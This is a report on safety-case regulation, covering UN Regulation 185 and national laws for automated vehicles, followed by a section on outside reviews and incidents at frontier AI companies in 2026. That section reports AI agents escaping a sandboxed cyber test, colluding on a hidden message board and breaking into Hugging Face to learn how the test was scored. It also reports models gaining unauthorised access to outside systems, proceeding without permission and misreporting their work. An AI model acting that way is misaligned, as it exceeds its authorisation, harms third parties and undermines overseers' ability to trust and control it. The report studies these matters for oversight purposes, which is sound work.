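The forum adopted two parallel texts because its members belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that countries applying Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer has to get its safety case accepted only once. The global technical regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

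Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals. Its delegate welcomed the drafters' recognition of this, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The June vote settled the text of Regulation 185, but in early December nobody could yet obtain an approval under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, published on the day of the vote, said the rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. However, a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives members of the 1958 Agreement six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the members would have to object to stop it. A member can also agree to the regulation but decline to apply it from the date it enters into force.

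### The manufacturer's duties

A company that wants to sell driverless taxis first needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use. Sidley notes that the draft called for periodic internal and external audits. The duties also extend to suppliers, so the firm that makes a taxi's radar would need a way to hear about failures on the road and pass on what it knows.

The company then writes the safety case, which starts by describing the conditions the taxi will drive in, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The case must show that, in those conditions, the taxi presents no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The taxi must obey traffic law, cope with foreseeable misuse and bring itself to a safe state if something fails.

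The drafters have also worked on a guidance document on applying the rules. One proposal for it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggests judging whether a safety case covers enough by considering the surroundings, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together. No single one is enough because, for example, the taxi company might have tested heavy rain and turns across oncoming traffic separately but never in combination.

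Definitions also affect coverage. An expert from Sentient Futures asked the drafters to count animals as road users, and others wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts put off the question because the draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

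The framework assumes that the driving software does not learn while the car is in use. This is sensible, because otherwise each taxi would gradually become a different system from the one the safety case covers. The company can still release new versions, but it needs a process for managing them.

The company must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. A late change to the global technical regulation, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and identify its limitations. If the taxi company's simulator modelled the effect of rain on the cameras but not on the lidar, the company would have to disclose this, and an assessor could then ask for wet-weather tests on a track.

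Test participants should also resemble the people the vehicle will meet. Under a proposal for the guidance, a company should not test only with engineers and should explain how it chose the number of participants. Under this proposal, the maker of the delivery robot would have had to explain why all its volunteers wore light jackets.

After the taxis go into service, the company must monitor them and report critical events promptly, with a follow-up within 30 days where required. It must also submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the reportable events include collisions, driving outside the permitted conditions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. Authorities would therefore hear about some near misses, which California's frontier AI law largely leaves out. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder and allow its driving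 system to be switched off remotely and kept off until someone restores authorisation.

### Handing control back to a person

The safety case for a Level 3 car needs one more claim, that the person in the driver's seat will take over in time. The Uber operator in Tempe failed to do so, although watching the road was part of her job.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already asked for stricter wording. Their proposals of autumn 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and to have shown an appropriate response before the car hands over control. The car would hand over gradually and could take control back if the person drove unsafely. If time ran out, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state.

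At the start of the handover, the car would also have to suspend any entertainment it provides or enables, such as a film on the dashboard screen. It would not have to stop a video on the person's own phone, like the show the Uber operator was streaming.

### Why there are few pass marks

Most vehicle regulations specify a test and a required result. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that these texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The texts do contain requirements for driving, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but no short series of tests could establish that a car meets that requirement.

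A fixed test also suits some vehicles badly. Testing whether a vehicle stops for a pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour is of little use for assessing a campus shuttle that never exceeds 20, or a lorry that uses only motorways. Once manufacturers know the exact test, they can tune their software to pass it without improving how it handles similar situations. A safety case lets each manufacturer choose evidence that fits its own vehicle, but the authority then has no common result for comparing vehicles.

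The human benchmark does not supply one either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, taking account of national differences, and no method would count as better than another.

The choice of method could decide the outcome. Suppose human drivers in the port city cause four injury crashes per million miles. Excluding drunk drivers lowers the rate to 3.5, and also excluding tired and distracted drivers lowers it to two. A taxi with a rate of three would be safer than the sober drivers but more dangerous than those who are also rested and attentive. Both groups are reasonable definitions of "careful" drivers, although the second seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

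Under a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, a collision during testing would not lead to automatic failure. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if its driving system had contributed, show before approval what it had done about the problem.

This may be difficult for the newest driving software, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding where to steer. Japan has warned that such "end-to-end" systems make it hard to see why the car did something, reproduce the event and trace the cause of an accident. In the Tempe crash, investigators could follow the system's changing classifications second by second, a record that an end-to-end system might not have left. Japan wants the drafters to identify the problems before deciding whether these systems need their own requirements.

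### Who judges the case

Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority or a designated technical service examines the safety case. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. A proposal for the guidance would let the assessor choose scenarios with the safety claims in mind, use simulation if the tool is suitable, and test the vehicle inside, at the edge of or outside its permitted conditions. For the taxi, an assessor might test whether the software keeps it out of a flooded street, as the company claims.

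The global technical regulation has to work in countries that may not have an approval authority, so its drafters replaced "approval authority or its designated technical service" in one paragraph with "assessment". Each country has to decide who does the assessment.

Countries that use Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive another country's approval, the British delegate answered that it covered only the authority granting it. A country may therefore have to accept a vehicle on the basis of a judgement its own experts never made. Since assessors may disagree about the same safety case, a manufacturer would have good reason to apply to the most lenient authority.

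Shared guidance is the main protection against this, but it will probably arrive late. Law firms expected it in 2026, but the September session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) puts its possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation 185 could be in force by then. Some countries had wanted to finish sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their own consultations.

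The regulation also has internal gaps that guidance may not be able to close. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. If a requirement has no assessment provision, an authority could reasonably ignore it because the regulation doesn't specify what to check, or could invent a check that no other authority uses. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it.

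In October the forum's working party on automated vehicles started a workshop where officials, manufacturers and inspection bodies can compare how they apply the rules. The secretaries come from the carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, whose members sell product inspection services. Both organisations know the practical problems well and have a commercial interest in how they are resolved.

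Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it. A developer could then sell the same system to several carmakers without a full assessment each time. This resembles the component safety case that Barrett and colleagues wanted from AI developers, and it has the same difficulty. A driving system's safety depends on the vehicle's brakes, sensors and size, so the requirements are hard to divide cleanly. The supplier might also withhold information from the carmaker, and after a crash each could blame the other. The British paper therefore suggested sharing the safety management requirements but still validating the system in actual vehicles.

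### Evidence that comes only from public roads

The EU had rules of this type four years before the UN, in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the type approval of fully automated vehicles. Its recitals exclude any requirement to monitor whether a driver is available, because nobody has to be ready to drive these vehicles. The 2022 text applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year.

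Under the EU regulation, manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication of what might be suitable. The UN rules give no such number. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the EU rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 in the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable.

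No manufacturer could demonstrate that rate before approval. By the formula used in the RAND calculation, it would need 30 million hours without a death to be 95 per cent confident. A full year's small series of 1,500 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive those hours. If the true rate were exactly one death in 10 million hours, the cars would be expected to kill three people over that period.

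When an authority approves a vehicle, it accepts a prediction about the vehicle's safety, and the first years of service show whether that prediction was right. Part of the testing therefore takes place on public roads. Passengers have chosen to ride in the car, but pedestrians and other drivers become part of the test without being asked.

The best argument for in-service monitoring is that any system of approval will miss some dangers, and without monitoring nobody would learn from them when they occur. Suppose a dangerous combination of road layout and weather occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving. A test fleet of 20 cars, each driven 10 hours a day, would meet it less than once a year. The 1,500 approved cars would meet it about 55 times a year. If the authority learns of the first few near misses, it can restrict the cars before somebody dies.

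Researchers are looking for indicators that give such warnings. The European Commission told the drafters about a test of how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. The test used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as riskier about 88 per cent of the time.

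These indicators are more useful for comparing a fleet from month to month than for judging single events, because crashes are so rare that most moments flagged as risky would still end harmlessly. The indicators are also based on human drivers. A computer that reacts faster might follow another car more closely without being any more dangerous, so a developer would have to check the indicators against its own vehicles.

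Monitoring only works if companies report honestly and authorities act. Cruise's first reports to the federal agency left out the dragging of the injured woman. The UN rules make such omissions easier to detect, because the vehicle must record safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve. It is less clear when authorities should act. SAE proposed guidance that treats a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This protects manufacturers from overreactions to single events, but it may delay action on a severe hazard that has occurred only once.

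In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA welcomed the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. The federation represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, and it has reason to be cautious because its members will share the road with the first approved cars.

### What still differs from country to country

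The two UN texts give countries a common structure. National laws will still differ in detail and in when they start.

| | Main text | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 185 and the EU's own Regulation 2022/1426 | Regulation 185 not yet in force; EU regulation amended in March 2026 |
| China | National standard GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026; compulsory for new types from July 2027 and for all types from July 2028 |
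| Canada | Global Technical Regulation 26, once in Canadian law | Government has consulted the public on the draft |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Draft safety principles issued in June 2026 |
| United States | Federal vehicle safety standards | Voluntary guidance under revision |

China helped lead the UN work and based its own standard on the draft, but its delegate told the other countries that the Chinese version has "additional and more detailed provisions". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and specifies what a Level 3 car must be able to do if the driver fails to take over, such as changing lanes on its way to a safe stop. A safety case written for Europe would therefore be a good start in China, but the manufacturer would need further evidence.

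Transport Canada's *United Nations global technical regulation automated driving systems* says that the government may adjust the text to suit Canadian law. In its consultation, the department asked whether Canadian driving conditions create risks that the UN text does not address. Provinces and territories will also have to deal with licensing, insurance, liability and traffic rules. For example, an automated taxi could meet the federal standard but have no legal driver whom a province could fine.

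Even within the EU, a single regulation could be read in different ways. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a book-length guide published by the Commission's research centre, appeared two years after the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) then amended the regulation three months before the UN vote.

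Countries differ on whether self-driving vehicles should carry a special lamp to show when they are driving themselves. Japan wants the lamp, and reports that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in four countries favour showing when a car is driving itself. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the proposed turquoise colour. Under one draft, described by GlobalAutoRegs, the lamp would come on automatically in countries that require it and stay off in countries that forbid it.

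### Britain's safety principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle also needs government authorisation before the law treats it as self-driving, and a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. UN approval would not replace this authorisation.

The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. In writing it, they must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Meeting the first aim does not guarantee the second. If cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains, each taxi might drive as well as a careful person, but the extra traffic could cause more deaths overall.

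The government issued ten draft principles in June 2026, with no numerical targets. The benchmark uses the same two adjectives as the UN text, "careful" and "competent", in a different order. British courts already judge dangerous and careless driving by what they would expect of a competent and careful driver, so they have applied the phrase for decades. But those cases concern single acts by individual people. A court can decide that no careful driver would have overtaken on a particular bend, but it has never had to decide how many mistakes a careful driver makes per million miles.

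Without numbers, officials can take account of new evidence and avoid defending an "acceptable" number of deaths. But developers cannot tell in advance how much evidence will be enough, and the public cannot check whether officials held two companies to the same standard. Britain's older criterion, "as low as reasonably practicable", has always had this weakness, but inspectors and courts have had half a century to work out what it means in practice.

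The Act is clearer about honesty, making it an offence for a responsible company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they need. The penalties are heavier when somebody dies or is seriously injured. Cruise's handling of its crash shows why the offence belongs in a law about safety cases, whose reliability depends on the information companies provide.

### "Objective terms" in American law

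The United States sponsored the global technical regulation with Canada, China, Japan, Britain and the European Commission, but American law makes the text hard to adopt. Federal motor vehicle safety standards must by statute be "stated in objective terms", but a safety case relies on an assessor's judgement that the argument is good enough.

The braking standard for cars is an example of the kind of standard Congress intended. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has to stop within 70 metres under specified conditions. The manufacturer can run the test before certifying the car, the government can repeat it afterwards, and both can tell from the stopping distance whether the car has passed.

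A federal appeals court applied the requirement strictly in 1972, in a case brought by Chrysler and other carmakers. It held that a compliance test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and must depend on instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The court sent back part of a rule on crash protection because the government had specified the test dummy, including its neck, so loosely that two dummies could both meet the specification and give different results. A standard that required a "convincing" safety case would have little chance of surviving a similar challenge, because whether a case is convincing is a matter of opinion.

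The requirement also serves a good purpose under self-certification, because a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles needs to know beforehand what counts as compliance. Otherwise it could sell 100,000 cars in good faith and then learn that an official found its safety argument weak.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets the standards, could try to get round the problem by requiring companies to have a safety case, because an inspector can check objectively whether it contains claims, arguments, evidence and a list of hazards. But the Nimrod safety case would have passed such a check. The law also defines these standards as minimum standards of vehicle performance, and how well a document is organised is not part of a vehicle's performance.

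A second approach would be to write objective tests for particular situations, such as a dummy pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. These would identify some dangerous vehicles and give the public results it could compare. They could not replace the safety case, because passing 50 tests does not show that a car can handle situations nobody thought to test. Tests would work well as a minimum, with the safety case covering the rest, but the safety case would still need a legal basis outside the federal standards.

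American law does allow officials to use judgement after a vehicle is on the road. The agency can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and no measurement can settle what is unreasonable. A safety case requires the same kind of judgement, but officials can usually apply it only once they have evidence of a problem.

In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft conflicted with existing standards. Members of the 1998 Agreement should start the process of adopting a regulation once the forum has established it, but a country that finds it cannot do so only has to give written notice and a reason. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text.

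The agency is instead revising its voluntary guidance, which can leave room for judgement because nobody can be fined for ignoring it. It plans to include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance and driverless deployment. The consultation opened on 31 July 2026 and will accept comments for a year, with draft chapters published one at a time. A developer that follows the UN rules abroad would probably find most of the guidance familiar, though one that sells only in the United States could disregard it.

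### Two bills in Congress

Congress wrote the rule about objective terms, so it can solve the legal problem by creating a separate duty to have a safety case. Two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would also expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

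One complaint about the SELF DRIVE Act is that regulators would see a safety case only if they asked for it, unlike the authorities that grant approvals under Regulation 185.

Keeping a safety case on file is still better than having no case. Engineers who know that an official may ask for it have a reason to record their assumptions, and after a crash investigators could compare those assumptions with what happened. If Uber had written down that one operator would remain attentive for a whole shift, the investigators would have had a specific claim to check. The comparison is only reliable if the company keeps a dated copy of the case for every software release, because otherwise it could hand over a version it had improved after the crash.

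Requiring every company to submit its safety case would not guarantee a proper review. The agency would need enough engineers to read the cases, and buyers might mistake an unread submission for official approval. As a practical compromise, the agency could collect every case and examine a sample, along with all cases for new types of service. Companies would still self-certify, but submitting a poor argument would be risky.

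The United States had no federal regulation on automated driving systems when Sidley reviewed the UN draft in March 2026. The two bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The UN drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments to their texts over the same period, with final proposals due by January 2029. Subjects under discussion include remote assistance, which the first version largely deferred, although companies such as Waymo already rely on it and have paid for outside audits of it.

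## Outside reviews and incidents at frontier AI companies in 2026

Frontier AI developers usually choose who reviews their safety arguments and how much the reviewers see, whereas an authority that doubts a safety case under UN Regulation 185 can refuse to approve the vehicle. In 2026, outsiders reviewed several of these AI safety arguments, and a series of incidents tested the safeguards the developers relied on.

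METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did much of the reviewing. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and the risk that those agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developers did not intend. METR also reviewed individual sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low.

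### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

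METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two versions of its review and advised people to read the one about the original text. Readers can therefore see the faults METR found before Anthropic dealt with them, which was not possible with TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo.

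METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had given METR more a year earlier, supplying redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

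Anthropic supports its argument with three main claims: that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from any misalignment that remains.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, they accepted an argument from inability but not one from trustworthiness or control. An assessor might similarly approve the delivery robot because it is too light to hurt anybody, without believing that it reliably stops for pedestrians. That approval would not apply to a heavier robot, and METR's would not apply to a much more capable model.

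The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so reassuring results from those methods are weaker evidence of safety. For example, if safe models would produce reassuring results 95 per cent of the time and dangerous models 80 per cent of the time, such results should raise a 50 per cent belief that the models are safe to only about 54 per cent.

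After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the strength of the monitoring, one of the argument's three supports. Six days later, Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

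In November METR assessed automated research again, this time with extensive internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing the automated research threshold is one of the policy's conditions for a compulsory outside review, so a company that makes this judgement itself also decides whether it needs a reviewer. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

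All three reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but those of May and October also found the company's argument inadequate. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that judgement. In their terms, METR agreed with Anthropic about safety but criticised its grounds for confidence. A regulator with the power to refuse permission could have sent the argument back, but METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic was free to keep using the models.

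### The break-in at Hugging Face

Serious incidents occurred despite the systems' limited capabilities. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

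OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already tracked cyberattacks as a severe risk, but requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. At Hugging Face, a test of agents' dangerous abilities gave the agents a chance to use those abilities against another company.

Researchers discovered the message board only later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, so the public depended largely on the company's willingness to disclose it and to let METR investigate.

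OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring everything a model does, including its written reasoning, and added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it.

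The table shows what followed. Its dates come from OpenAI, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and pauses internal work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
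| 18 August | It announces a pause in some model work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 3 September | It announces that GPT-6 Astra has reached the critical level for cybersecurity |
| 20 September | An agent in training reaches a public chatbot from a system that should have had no internet access |
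| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

The decision of 7 August shows the framework working as written, because OpenAI restricted work inside the company as well as the release.

The September incident tested the new precautions. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. So detection worked much better than the response, a weakness the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues had left unresolved. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

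### What Anthropic's first search missed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of model activity but missed some from tests that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and one recorded a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

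METR's involvement had therefore improved the search before METR read anything, because the company had to gather its evidence for an outsider. A confidential internal review might never have required the same work.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan selected 9.2 million (about 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that such incidents are not common, but weaker evidence that there were only four. A search that missed one incident in five would still have a 41 per cent chance of finding all four (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

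The tests all came from one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected them to the internet although the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin raised the letter and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled it better. A safety engineer would not have to choose between the two explanations, because mistakes in setting up a test are foreseeable and a developer needs to know what its model will do when one occurs.

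Axios reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create false online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the model because internal tests showed that it did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not stay well enough within the tasks that users had authorised and did not report accurately enough on what it had done. In some tests it continued with a project without asking for permission.

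The Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for either failing, so the decision depended on a separate alignment standard. In June, METR (2026) had plotted incidents on two scales that correspond closely to these failings, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and the other for how deceptive it was. A shared standard could start from measures like these because they apply to any developer's agents.

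Jain said OpenAI had to make a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, but a model that persists may also be more likely to go beyond its instructions. The company gave up a planned launch, which is good evidence that its internal standard can override commercial plans.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Neither Rai nor Mint gives the test scores, the pass mark or the name of the person or committee that made the decision. The UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but that was the version before GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Without a published pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the new model had improved enough to meet the standard or the company had relaxed it.

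### California's lawsuit and the federal investigation

By late October, California and 15 other states were investigating OpenAI's safety practices, according to TRT Haber's account of Anthropic's share filing (*Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

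A claim of this kind, based on foreseeable harm, does not depend on SB 53, which requires a company to follow its published framework but does not require its safeguards to be adequate. Whether OpenAI followed its framework would therefore not decide the claim by itself.

Either side could still use the framework as evidence. The state could point out that OpenAI had listed cyberattacks as a severe risk years earlier, which would make it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. OpenAI could reply that it had followed a careful process that other developers also use. A detailed industry standard would help a court judge that reply, but none existed when the break-in happened.

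In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices and cannot sue under SB 53. But if a company falsely told customers that it followed certain safety rules, the published rules could help prove deception, whether they appeared in a document for regulators or a voluntary one.

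Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework, its document for regulators, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. The incidents at both companies happened during testing, before any release, so a binding promise would have been most useful for internal deployment.

### Proposals for independent audits

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic promised to start at once and has said it will give six METR staff this access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety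 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Continuous access would cover training as well as release and let evaluators choose what to examine. In October, they could examine only what Anthropic had included in its report, and a developer is unlikely to report a hazard it has not noticed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The comparison with banks is weakest on this last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic's evaluators depend on the company's policy. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will have a legal basis, as would the verification organisations in the federal FRONTIER Act, although these auditors might see less than an embedded team.

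#### Independence and payment

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with employees of some of them. One co-author of its November work received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

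Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably bar many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. Rules that strict would be hard to apply at first, because few people understand frontier models well and most of them know each other. Disclosure and recusal rules are a reasonable start, but they should become stricter as more auditors enter the field.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies. However, they give it access to their models and free tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for its own research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing this support. Donations may also be insufficient to fund regular audits of every developer. METR's November study of a single question, the speed of research at Anthropic, took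 four people 11 weeks.

Under the federal draft of June 2026, developers would have hired their own auditors. This would have provided enough money for audits, but an auditor that wanted another contract would have had a reason to be lenient. New York will charge large developers to fund the office that enforces its law. A state could fund audits the same way and assign the auditors itself.

#### Levels of assurance

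Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. Under limited assurance, the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest a company's statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance requires enough testing to support a positive opinion that the statement is fair. In its October review, METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's argument but found serious weaknesses in the argument itself, so the review did not offer even limited assurance about it.

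In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may just have learned to pass them.

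Her objection applies most strongly to audits of whether a model is safe. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on narrower questions whose answers would have been useful in 2026, such as whether a company ran the tests it described, how many training runs it monitored and how quickly staff responded to alerts. On the risk itself, auditors could give a judgement and explain their doubts, as METR did, without calling that judgement a certificate.

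#### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that audits could reveal secrets to competitors or attackers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence this concern can keep from the public. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence.

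Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

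The second reason deserves more weight than the first, since a company can call almost anything commercially sensitive. OpenAI published richer data on the same question later in November, so companies can publish at least some of this evidence. But OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, and a company that found a larger increase may have more to hide from competitors.

A developer can keep evidence from competitors and still share it with other experts. A government institute could examine the redacted evidence in confidence and report whether it agreed with METR. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the institute might well reach a different conclusion. But each additional reader would increase the chance of a leak, and the institute would need security as strict as the developer's own.
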